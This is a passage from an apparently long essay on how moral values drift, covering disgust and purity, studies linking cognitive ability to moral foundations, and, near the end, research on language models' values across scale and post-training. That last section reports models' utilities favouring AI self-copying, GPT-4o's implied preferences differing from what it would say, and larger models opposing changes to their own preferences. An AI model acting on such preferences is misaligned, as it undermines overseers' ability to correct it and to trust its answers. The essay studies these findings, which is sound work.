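If disgust evolved for this purpose, we might expect people who feel it more strongly to fall ill less often. The evidence is mixed. *Italian validation of the body odor disgust scale* cites recent work in which these people caught fewer infections, but *Disgust Sensitivity Is Not Associated with Health in a Rural Bangladeshi Sample* reports no such link. The Bangladeshi result doesn't rule out a benefit in the past or elsewhere today, because disgust may not protect people in a village where everyone drinks the same dirty water.

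*Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* describes a rival to the disease theory, in which disgust grew out of an older aversion to bitter and possibly poisonous food and only later extended to things like faeces. Disgust at faeces would then be an exaptation in Gould and Vrba's sense. The psychologist Paul Rozin notes that infants don't reject faeces at all, which fits this account and also suggests that children have to learn what is disgusting, much as young monkeys have to learn to fear snakes.

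### Why disgust should err towards false alarms

A forager finds a fruit with a brown patch. *No Way, That's Gross!* points out that eating a rotten fruit costs far more than passing up a good one. Let A be the cost of a false alarm (refusing a good fruit), M the cost of a miss (eating a bad one), and p the chance that the fruit is bad. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and eating it has an expected cost of p × M. Refusing is therefore the better choice when

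p > A / (A + M)

If a serious infection is 99 times as harmful as a lost meal, a forager should refuse any fruit with more than a 1 per cent chance of being bad. If 2 per cent of fruits with brown patches are bad, the forager should refuse all of them, even though 98 per cent are safe to eat.

| Cost of eating a bad fruit | Share of fruits that are bad | Total cost of eating 100 | Total cost of refusing 100 |
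|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.5% | 49.5 | 99.5 |
| 99 | 2% | 198 | 98 |
| 9 | 2% | 18 | 98 |
| 9 | 20% | 180 | 80 |

The third row shows what happens if medicine makes infections much less harmful. The threshold rises from 1 to 10 per cent, but someone who inherited the old threshold will still refuse the fruit. Refusing 100 fruits used to save 100 units of fitness, but now it wastes 80. This is drift in results, caused by a society's better medical knowledge.

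False alarms also tend to go uncorrected. A forager who refuses a suspicious fruit doesn't find out whether it was bad. In the same way, people who start avoiding something harmless may never discover their mistake.

The same formula applies to care, where a false alarm is helping a child who isn't one's own and a miss is ignoring one who is. Suppose a parent loses 1 unit by comforting someone else's child and 99 by ignoring her own. She should then respond whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the crying child is hers. But if helping means raising the child for twenty years, and she loses 99 units by doing this for someone else's child, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. Selection should therefore produce sympathy that spreads easily, while help that requires a large sacrifice should spread much less.

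### Food, sex, outsiders and ideas

Evolution could easily have selected directly for an aversion to rotten meat, but many food rules have nothing to do with rot. In interviews by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, Brahmins in India condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues) explains that the Brahmins believed this would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. A death in the family doesn't make well-cooked chicken more likely to carry disease, so this rule must be largely cultural.

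Sex can transmit disease, and inbreeding harms children, so selection could have favoured some sexual aversions. *Visually Activating Pathogen Disgust* treats avoidance of pathogens as the likely foundation of disgust, which may then have extended to sex and morality. Men's attempts to be certain of their paternity probably explain some rules about female chastity, even without disgust. But the risk of infection doesn't explain why moralists in Victorian England condemned masturbation. Even incest rules vary, since some societies forbid sex with an older brother's wife and others prescribe it.

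The false-alarm argument is weaker when applied to outsiders. In one theory, people treat an unfamiliar appearance as a sign of disease, which would make prejudice a by-product of an oversensitive alarm. *Pathogens and Immigrants*, a critical appraisal of this theory, compares such errors to food allergies, in which the immune system attacks something harmless. But people can lose much more by avoiding a stranger than by avoiding a fruit, because the stranger might be a trading partner, an ally or a mate. If the loss from avoiding a healthy stranger is 20 and the loss from an infection is still 99, avoidance is worthwhile only when the chance of infection exceeds about 17 per cent (20 / 119). The theory therefore explains keeping one's distance during a first meeting better than it explains refusing all contact.

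Ideas cannot carry germs, so the formula doesn't apply to them, but people still react to some thoughts as though they were dirty. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked Christian fundamentalists to consider how Jesus's life might have gone differently, for example if Joseph had left Mary. The fundamentalists were the most likely to reject such speculation, and considering it prompted them to reaffirm their faith. This reaction could be a by-product of disgust, or it could be ordinary group loyalty that people happen to describe in terms of dirt.

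### Why the two might differ in stability

Tetlock and colleagues define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite significance, so that its members refuse to compare it with money or other everyday goods. Other researchers call these protected values. For example, parents who named a price for their child would show that they did not understand what being a parent involves. In the experiments, people responded to proposals to put a price on such things by getting angry at whoever suggested them and by performing acts of "moral cleansing" that reaffirmed their own values.

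This suggests the hypothesis that people tend to weigh violations of care by how many victims there are and how badly they suffer, but treat purity as a flat prohibition. If so, purity should hold up better than care when people acquire options that make violations more rewarding.

Suppose someone counts each victim of an action as a loss of 10 and refuses whenever the total loss exceeds the gain. With a gain of 50, she will accept five victims but not six. If new technology raises the gain to 5,000, she will accept up to 500. If the technology also raises the number of victims from five to 5,000, she will refuse an action she used to accept. Her principle stays the same, but her verdicts change with the stakes. Someone with a flat prohibition would refuse in all these cases, for as long as she regards the action as forbidden.

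The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from a study by Joshua Rottman and Liane Young. People thought it worse to starve many goats than to starve one, but the number mattered less when the offence was having sex with goats. Gray and colleagues object that sex with a goat is also extremely unusual, so one instance may be enough to convince people that something is wrong with the person who did it, whatever they think about purity. Rottman and Young deliberately did not match the acts for strangeness, because they regard strangeness as part of what makes an act impure. Their result therefore cannot settle whether purity or strangeness alone explains the difference.

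In his best-known experiment, Jonathan Haidt asked people why it would be wrong for a brother and sister to have loving, safe and consensual sex, and he answered every harm they suggested. They eventually ran out of reasons but still condemned it. This looks like a purity judgement that argument can't change. But critics doubt that people believed the story's assurances that nobody would be hurt, and someone who still suspects harm has a reason to keep objecting.

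Research on sacred values shows that people refuse to trade off some values, but it does not show that purity is unusual in this respect. Tetlock and colleagues include racial equality and individual liberty among their examples, and many people treat human life the same way. Most people also refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge, treating the harm as flatly prohibited. The hypothesis therefore has to be that people protect purity from trade-offs more often than care, and these experiments did not compare the two.

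People may also protect their values less firmly than they claim. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may not match what their community declares priceless. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a violation of a sacred value once somebody presents it as a routine decision, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A hospital administrator who would be outraged by a proposal to sell a child's life might approve a budget that has the same effect.

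There is little evidence about stability over time. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied 30 supporters of an associate of Al Qaeda and found that nearly all the values they held sacred were still sacred six months later. Six months is short, though, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns against generalising from people selected for their extreme views.

### The case for purity being less stable

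Even when people hold a prohibition absolutely, what it prohibits can change between generations. In early Puritan sermons, according to Gray and colleagues, purity meant a perfect state of godliness. During the 1700s it came to mean resisting "sordid passions". By 1888 the American doctor John Harvey Kellogg was linking it to healthy children and beautiful bodies. Today many American conservatives associate purity with chastity, while liberals are more likely to see impurity in pollution or genetically modified food.

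Care has changed too, but mostly by extending to new objects while keeping the old ones. People who came to oppose cruelty to animals still objected to cruelty to children. Gray and colleagues point out that rival theories of morality share central examples of harm, such as child abuse and murder, but have no comparable set for purity. The comparison is slightly unfair, since they are discussing how researchers use the word "purity". Still, concern for purity can attach to pork in one country and beef in another, so culture evidently determines much of what it applies to.

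The false-alarm argument may explain how purity can be both rigid and arbitrary. Because people who avoid something harmless rarely find out that it is harmless, a group could keep almost any taboo for centuries while a neighboring group keeps a different one. Purity would then be stable within each group as long as parents passed it on, but unstable when people moved or converted. Care depends on a more reliable signal, because victims everywhere cry out when somebody hurts them.

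### Is purity a distinct concern?

Gray and colleagues deny that purity is one thing, as the hypothesis has so far assumed. They reviewed 158 papers and found about nine meanings: avoiding pathogens, avoiding what is disgusting, chastity, keeping to the natural order, respecting God, spiritual integrity, self-control, pure thoughts, and not being immoral in general. The average definition combined three or four of these. About three quarters of the definitions explicitly or implicitly contrasted purity with harm, so they conclude that researchers have used the word for whatever people condemn when there is no obvious victim.

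Researchers could be confused about purity even if the people they study are not. Gray and colleagues are also defending their own theory that every moral judgement comes from perceiving that someone is harming someone vulnerable. But they also cite evidence that American participants rated the standard examples of impurity as less similar to one another than the standard examples of harm or disloyalty were.

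Their strongest evidence concerns disgust, which moral foundations theory treats as the typical emotion of purity. Researchers have tried to make people's moral judgements harsher with dirty desks, disgusting videos and foul smells. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined such experiments, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. After they corrected for journals' preference for positive results, the effect was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. The uncorrected effect was also larger for offences unrelated to purity. This is good evidence that passing disgust doesn't cause moral condemnation, but weaker evidence about the effects of a lifelong aversion to a particular food.

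Gray and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.89 between ratings of how harmful and how impure various acts are. They suggest that people may use "impure" as another word for "immoral". But people may use "harmful" in the same way, so the correlation fits their theory no better than it fits the view that people first condemn an act and then apply any negative label to it.

If Gray and colleagues are right, the stability hypothesis fails in its present form. Differences between care and purity should disappear once researchers compare acts that are equally strange and serious. People should also revise purity rules in response to arguments about who gets hurt. A Brahmin who stopped believing that the chicken endangers his father's soul would lose his main reason for the rule, which on this reading was always about care for the dead. Gray and colleagues accept that some of the nine meanings,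 including avoiding pathogens, may each deserve study, so a narrower hypothesis about one of them could survive.

### Rules that protect self-control

Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022), in *Moral disciplining*, explain one large part of purity differently, the condemnation of pleasures such as drinking, gambling, gluttony and lust. Cooperation often takes self-control, because people must give up something now, such as the proceeds of a theft, in return for other people's trust later. People who believe that indulgence weakens self-control will therefore see a harmless pleasure as a threat to everyone else. On this theory, selection favoured a disposition to condemn cheats, and that disposition produces puritanical rules when people hold this belief about indulgence.

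The theory explains several details that disgust doesn't. Gluttons crave delicious food, not rotten food. The Konso, farmers in Ethiopia, reserved alcohol for old men, who they thought had more self-control. Confucius condemned the popular music of the state of Zheng as seductive but prescribed classical music, which he thought restrained the appetites. In a British survey that Fitouchi and colleagues cite, fear of violence explained 23.5 per cent of the variation in hostility towards heroin addicts, and fear of contagion 0.9 per cent.

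*Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control* (Fitouchi and Nettle, 2025) reports five more recent experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, that support the same conclusion. People who thought indulgence made others less self-controlled and less cooperative were more likely to condemn it. The causation could partly run the other way, because people who already disapprove of drinkers may be more willing to believe that drinkers cheat.

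On this account, how long a puritanical rule lasts depends on how dangerous people think the pleasure is. Suppose villagers believe that one evening of drinking in 20 ends in a fight that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 5 units per evening, so a ban is worthwhile if the pleasure of drinking is worth 3. If they come to believe that only one evening in 100 ends in such a fight, the expected harm falls to 1 and the ban is no longer worthwhile. Fitouchi and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why, in the World Values Surveys, almost every society that grew richer gradually gave up puritanical values. Greater wealth came with contraception, schooling and weaker religion, any of which could also have caused the decline. But if purity is a prohibition that nothing can outweigh, its decline is hard to explain.

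The theory can still allow for rigid rules. A man who doubts his self-control may do better to give up alcohol completely than to allow himself exceptions, because he will find a reason for one every evening. He would refuse to make trade-offs because he knows he makes bad ones when tempted. He could drop the rule if he came to trust himself.

Fitouchi and colleagues leave contamination out of their definition of puritanism. DiMaggio, Gray and Kachanoff (2023), in *Purity is still a problem*, reply that this leaves too much unexplained. For example, nobody thinks that a man who eats chicken after his father's death will stop repaying his loans. DiMaggio and colleagues argue that perceived harm explains both puritanical and contamination rules, including rules justified by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Kollareth and Russell (2023), by contrast, welcome an explanation in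 terms of cooperation because they find no feature unique to purity violations, whether disgust, a tainted soul or a reduced concern with intentions.

In *Purity is linked to cooperation but not necessarily through self-control*, Murray, Amaya and Jiménez-Leal accept that purity is linked to cooperation but question whether self-control explains the link. Another possible explanation is group membership. Gray and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 700,000 Twitter posts in which people who used similar amounts of purity language tended to be closer in the social network. The other moral foundations did not show this pattern. Shared religion might explain the result. But if purity rules do mark who belongs to a group, they could survive long after people stop worrying about self-control, and a group might prefer an arbitrary rule because outsiders would not follow it by accident.

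An experiment could separate these accounts. Researchers could recruit people who condemn a pleasure such as dancing, then persuade some of them that it hurts nobody, living or dead, and others that it leaves dancers' self-control intact. If purity is a distinct concern, both groups should keep condemning it. The first group should relent if Gray's theory is right, and the second if Fitouchi's is. The researchers would have to check that people's beliefs had changed, which Haidt's critics say he failed to ensure. To test the stability hypothesis as well, they would need to include acts of cruelty that seem equally strange and serious, and vary the number of victims and the reward for allowing each act. They would also need to ask the same people years later how firmly they object and what they now object to.

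## Do people with higher cognitive ability hold different moral values?

Surveys can test a prediction of Singer's escalator. If reasoning draws people towards equal concern for everyone, the best reasoners should on average care most about strangers, and perhaps be least attached to rules about chastity and rank. Researchers have looked for such differences since at least 1941. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, finds recurring problems in how they chose participants and measured intelligence. Recent studies are much larger, but their results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

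### Weaker endorsement of all six foundations

Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) and a set of reasoning tests to 1,320 people in the United Kingdom. People who scored higher on the reasoning tests endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly, including care.

*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the two studies by Zakharin and Bates. In the first, 802 people answered the questionnaire, and 463 of them took verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning tests about two weeks later. In the second, 857 new people completed the questionnaire and the tests in one session. Zakharin and Bates compared four hypotheses, which they registered before the second study. Higher ability might make no difference,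 strengthen every foundation, weaken every foundation, or strengthen care and equality while weakening the rest. Both studies supported the third hypothesis, a general weakening, rather than the fourth, which best fits Singer's argument.

| Foundations | Coefficient, first study | Coefficient, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Care and equality | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity | −0.24 | −0.25 |

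A coefficient of −0.25 means that people one standard deviation higher in ability are, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation lower in endorsement. If we picked two people at random, the more able one would endorse the group of values that includes purity less strongly about 58 per cent of the time, and the group that includes care less strongly about 56 per cent of the time.

The abstract gives coefficients only for the two groups, so care and purity might each differ from the average of their group. It also reports no test of whether the groups differ. A rough calculation suggests that the difference is not reliable in either study alone. If the two groups correlate at about 0.4, the gap was 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.05 in the first study, and 0.07 with a standard error of about 0.04 in the second. Pooling the studies makes the difference borderline.

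Purity stands out because people with high verbal ability scored lower on it than their general ability would predict. Zakharin and Bates suggest that these people may use their skill with language to argue against norms that restrict them. Another possibility is that they read more, and so encounter more people who reject those norms.

### Benevolence among job applicants

In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, Anglim and Marty (2024) studied 15,552 Australian adults who completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of values. More intelligent people gave more weight to benevolence, which means helping others, and to universalism, which includes tolerance and understanding. They gave less weight to security, tradition and conformity.

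*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that all the links between intelligence and values were weak, and that the positive ones came entirely from crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and vocabulary. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted only a lower concern for security and tradition. These results fit poorly with Singer's escalator, which depends on reasoning, because they point to learning. The participants were also applying for jobs, and those with the best vocabularies may have been the best at guessing which values an employer would want.

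The British and Australian results may be compatible. Researchers usually score Schwartz's values relative to a person's average rating, so the scores measure priorities. Someone who rates care at 4.0 and purity at 2.8 endorses both less than someone who rates them at 4.2 and 3.2, but puts care further ahead of purity. More intelligent people could therefore endorse every moral value a little less and still give concern for others a higher priority.

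### Gifts to strangers

Records of what people do avoid some of these problems. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) linked the test scores of 1.2 million Swedish conscripts to registers of charitable gifts, voting and car ownership decades later. In *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, Petrova (2026) reports that men one standard deviation higher in ability were 40 per cent more likely to donate, 31 per cent more likely to vote in a European election and 14 per cent more likely to own a car that ran on a cleaner fuel.

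These are relative increases. In Elinder and Erixson's 2023 manuscript of the same title, which has slightly different estimates, the increase in donating was 7.1 percentage points, from roughly 17 to 24 per cent of men. Men with the highest test scores were more than five times as likely to donate as men with the lowest.

Able men also tend to come from families that encourage giving, so Elinder and Erixson compared nearly 6,000 pairs of male twins. The manuscript gives these increases for one standard deviation of ability:

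| Behaviour | All men | Between twin brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Family background and shared genes therefore explain a large part of the link with giving and most of the link with voting. The result for cars was barely significant in the manuscript and not in the published version. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports that education partly explains the pattern but differences in income do not. About 3,000 women who had volunteered for military service showed similar patterns for giving and voting.

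This is the best evidence for Singer's prediction, because the recipients were mostly strangers. But Elinder and Erixson mention other explanations that fit the view that selection keeps morality advantageous. Generosity may advertise a person's abilities, and intelligent people may better understand how favours return to them. The register counted anyone who gave at least 200 kronor (about 20 dollars) to one charity. Giving that little, like giving a pint of blood, barely reduces the donor's fitness. The study doesn't cover informal help, such as helping a neighbour move house. In laboratory games, where researchers watch people share money, more intelligent players have been more generous in some studies, less generous in others and no different in a few.

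### The effect of going to college

If knowledge matters more than raw reasoning, ability should have different effects on people who learn different things. *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* (Isen, Ludeke and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,769 young people in Minnesota and found such a difference. The study measured their attitudes at 17, 24 and 29 with questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict parental discipline (Petrova, 2026, *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*).

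At 17, intelligence was unrelated to these attitudes, and teenagers who later went to college were slightly more traditional than those who didn't. Those who never attended college became slightly more traditional during their twenties, whatever their intelligence, while those who attended became less traditional. The most intelligent of them changed most, especially if they went on to graduate school.

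The researchers questioned the same people repeatedly, so this is real drift in the values people endorse. But the students had entered a new environment, and ability affected how much their values changed there. They had not become more intelligent relative to other people their age. Isen and colleagues think able students absorb more of what their professors teach. They also consider that able students may be quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige and adopt them. And people who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which could make them more traditional.

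*College and the "Culture War"* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used a national survey that followed American teenagers until they were 23 to 29, and controlled for family background, school grades, religion and earlier attitudes. Higher education made no clear difference to a combined score for care and fairness, but it was associated with a lower combined score for loyalty, authority and purity. On the second score, graduates in the humanities, arts and social sciences were 0.34 standard deviations lower than people who never enrolled, and those who continued to graduate study were 0.42 lower. Science and engineering graduates were 0.21 lower, and the difference for business graduates was close to zero.

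A general improvement in reasoning would not obviously affect historians more than accountants, so the content of the courses probably matters. Graduates in most fields were also more likely than people without college to believe in definite rights and wrongs, so the students did not lose confidence in morality. However, Broćić and Miles measured moral foundations only once, at the end, so their evidence of change is weaker than that of Isen and colleagues.

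Care thus looks more stable than purity in this setting, contrary to the hypothesis that purity is more stable because people treat it as an absolute prohibition. However, that hypothesis was about people who face larger rewards for breaking a rule, whereas students face new arguments and new friends.

Political attitudes fit the same pattern. Clearer Thinking reports that meta-analyses have found correlations of about −0.20 to −0.25 between IQ and right-wing attitudes. In its own data, IQ correlated with progressive views at 0.23 on social questions but only 0.11 on economic ones. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* offers an explanation that doesn't require people's moral foundations to change. Liberals are persuaded mainly by arguments about harm and fairness, but they have to understand an argument to recognise that it is about harm or fairness. People with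 the same foundations would then form different opinions if they differed in cognitive ability.

### Sacrificing one person to save five

Singer's principle also tells people to accept a smaller harm to prevent a greater one, and he took Joshua Greene's brain-scan studies as a sign that this judgement comes from reasoning. If the judgement depended on the ability to reason, more intelligent people should be more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge.

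In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) tested whether people with higher cognitive ability are more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. They studied 675 people in three studies, two with Belgian students and one with North Americans recruited online. Participants took a test of logic or vocabulary and judged whether such sacrifices were appropriate. The correlation between ability and approval was −0.02. In the main analysis, the evidence favoured no link over the expected positive link by a factor of 7.2. Under other starting assumptions, it still favoured no link, by factors from 2.7 to almost 200.

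Bostyn and colleagues distinguish the ability to reason from the motivation to do it. Some earlier studies found that people who did well on trick questions, where a hasty answer is usually wrong, were more willing to sacrifice one person, but other studies did not replicate this. Singer could therefore reply that people must choose to reason before the escalator can move them. That reply would protect his account of reasoning, but it would also mean that greater ability need not change anyone's values.

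The dilemmas test only one part of impartiality, and Singer himself came to accept that an impartial person might refuse to kill. Bostyn and colleagues note that cognitive ability might be related to the other part, helping people regardless of who they are, and the Swedish data on gifts suggest that it is.

### How a score can fall while conduct stays the same

Zakharin and Bates's results don't imply that intelligent people treat others worse. Agreeing with a statement on the MFQ-2 always raises the score, so people who agree readily will score higher on everything. Suppose two women have the same values and would both give themselves 4 for care and 3 for purity if they used the scale in the same way. If one agrees readily and answers 0.3 higher, while the other keeps thinking of exceptions and answers 0.3 lower, the first will score 4.3 and 3.3 and the second 3.7 and 2.7.

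| | Care | Purity | Care minus purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees readily | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Thinks of exceptions | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

If able people tend to resemble the second woman, all six of their scores will be lower, which is the pattern Zakharin and Bates found. The difference between two foundations is safer to interpret because this bias cancels out. In their data, that leaves the small, borderline gap between the two groups of foundations.

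This probably isn't the whole explanation, because more able people evidently don't avoid high ratings on every scale. When 581 of the Swedish men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10, their ratings were 0.15 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability.

Even a real decline in concern may leave conduct unchanged. A father will get up for a crying baby as long as his concern outweighs his wish to sleep. If his concern weakens but still outweighs that wish, he will still get up. Conduct can also change while concern stays the same, for example when a man learns which charities are effective and starts to give. This drift in results would not show up in a survey of his values.

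### What happens when ability rises

Nearly all of these studies compare more able people with less able people, which is weak evidence about what would happen if a person's ability increased. Suppose a country has two communities. One has poor schools and strict purity rules, with an average IQ of 90 and an average purity score of 4. The other has good schools and lax rules, with averages of 110 and 3. Within each community, ability and purity are unrelated. A national survey would find that more intelligent people care less about purity, but if the IQ of a child in the first community rose from 90 to 110, we would still expect that child to score 4.

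Comparing twins controls for differences between communities and families, but not for everything that could make one twin both more able and more generous. The effect of ability also depends on a person's surroundings. PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting but early hardship cuts this benefit* describes research in which the link between intelligence and trusting other people was about half as strong among people who had a disadvantaged childhood. The link was also weaker in poorer countries, according to the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*. This may be because intelligent people learn sooner than others when trust is a mistake, as it may be in a dangerous neighbourhood.

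Some effects of ability may also depend on being more able than other people. If intelligent students adopt progressive views because those views are prestigious, making everyone more intelligent would not necessarily make everyone more progressive.

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2011 study by James, cited by Elinder and Erixson, which looked at cognitive decline rather than increase. It followed elderly Americans and found that they gave less to charity as their cognitive ability declined. Because it tracked the same people over time, lifelong differences between them can't explain the drop. But failing health often accompanies cognitive decline and may itself reduce giving, and someone who can no longer manage her bank account may stop giving without caring any less.

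A better study would raise ability in some people but not others, chosen at random or nearly so. For example, a country might extend compulsory schooling in some districts several years before others. Researchers would measure the same people's values before and after, using a questionnaire in which agreeing with half the statements raises the score and agreeing with the other half lowers it. They would also track people's gifts and other conduct. To separate the effect of better reasoning from that of the lessons' content, they could perhaps compare students given extra mathematics with students given extra history.

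Such a study would have to be large. If the extra schooling raised ability by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of ability caused purity to fall by 0.25, purity would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations. A study that surveyed each group once would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall. To show that purity fell more than care, it would need roughly 100,000 per group if the difference were as small as in the British data. Measuring the same people repeatedly would reduce these numbers. Population registers like Sweden's are big enough, but they contain no questions about purity.

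## Do language models' values shift with scale and further training?

Developers of language models can come closer to testing whether values change as intelligence increases than researchers who study people, because nobody can double a person's intelligence and then ask about her values again. Developers train small and large versions of the same model, and they can train each version further on whatever they choose.

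A language model first learns to predict the next word in human writing. Predicting what a kind doctor or a swindler would write requires some representation of what such people care about, so the model picks up many conflicting sets of values that nobody chose for it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to give answers like those that raters preferred. Both methods score only the answers, so two models that give the same answers score the same even if different values produced them, much as natural selection does not favour one animal over another if they behave alike.

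Researchers can measure a model's stated values by asking it how wrong an act is, its choices by making it pick between two outcomes, and its conduct by giving it a task and watching what it does. People who say on a questionnaire that lying is wrong sometimes lie at work, and a model's answers may predict its conduct just as poorly.

### Care and sanctity in larger models

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared the stated values of 21 models from six companies with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models rated 116 short scenarios from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one care scenario, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. In one sanctity scenario, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner.

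On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The largest gap was on loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Kirgis describes this as a shift from values like loyalty and authority towards care, fairness and liberty. The evidence that more capable models rate sanctity lower is less clear than the evidence that models as a group rate it low.

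Zakharin and Bates found a different pattern in British adults, with more able people also endorsing care less. The models look more like the American graduates that Broćić and Miles studied, who scored lower only on loyalty, authority and purity. That would make sense if the shift came from the text the models learned from and how companies trained them, rather than from better reasoning. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train for. In one of the loyalty scenarios, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

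Models that judged violations of care more harshly also tended to judge violations of sanctity more harshly, perhaps because companies work hard to prevent offensive output of any kind.

The comparison can't show that size itself changes values, because a company's larger models are often newer too and have usually had different post-training. Kirgis also relied on a single human sample, published in 2015, so the gap may partly reflect changes in American opinion since then.

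### More consistent choices

A small model that answers at random has no values that could drift. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of larger models are consistent enough to count as values. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first.

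They then looked for a set of utilities, or scores for how much a model values each outcome, that would predict its choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

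The fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano and a piano to a parrot. A model that chose at random within each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent.

More capable models also had more similar values, even when different companies had made them. This seems to count against Soares's expectation that capable minds would converge in their beliefs but not in their goals. But the models may have converged because they learned from much of the same text, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect, and minds with less in common might not converge.

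Mazeika and colleagues used one measure that closely resembles Hamilton's rule. They scored some outcomes by how much the outcome would help an AI to be copied, multiplied by how similar the copies would be to the model answering the question. Models' utilities were moderately correlated with these scores, a result the researchers call preliminary. The models had no long history of selection for self-copying that could explain this, but they could have learned from human writing that survival and descendants are good to have. More reassuringly, the researchers also found that larger models increasingly disfavoured outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

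Models' choices did not always match what they said or did. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but the utilities still don't explain many of the answers.

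Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This might suggest that values become more stable with capability, but the models were only choosing between descriptions of futures. Mazeika and colleagues saw no sign that the models actively resist retraining. When the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in scenarios the training had not covered.

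### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour

If more capable models had increasingly coherent values that differed from what developers intended, their mistakes should become more systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by dividing models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For example, suppose somebody repeatedly asks a model to set a heater to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, the bias is 3, the variance is 0 and the error is 9. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its average is 20, so the bias is 0, but the variance and the error are both 9. The first model behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the second is merely unreliable. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the model's error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

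The researchers measured incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. When the researchers split the answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer answers were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern.

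On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, they were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 2 and variance falls from 4 to 3, total error halves but incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent.

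Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would weaken Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes that a capable agent will pursue its drives effectively. However, developers can reduce variance more easily than bias. Averaging six independent answers would cut a variance of 3 to 0.5 but leave the bias unchanged, although averaging is harder when the model takes irreversible actions. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers that training had presumably rewarded. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to dominate in capable models if developers reward the wrong thing.

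These findings are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*. A model can consistently choose the same outcome when it has to answer with a single letter and still behave erratically over hundreds of steps, so coherent choices are weak evidence that a model will act coherently during a long task.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Comparing finished models doesn't show when they acquired their values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, for example whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

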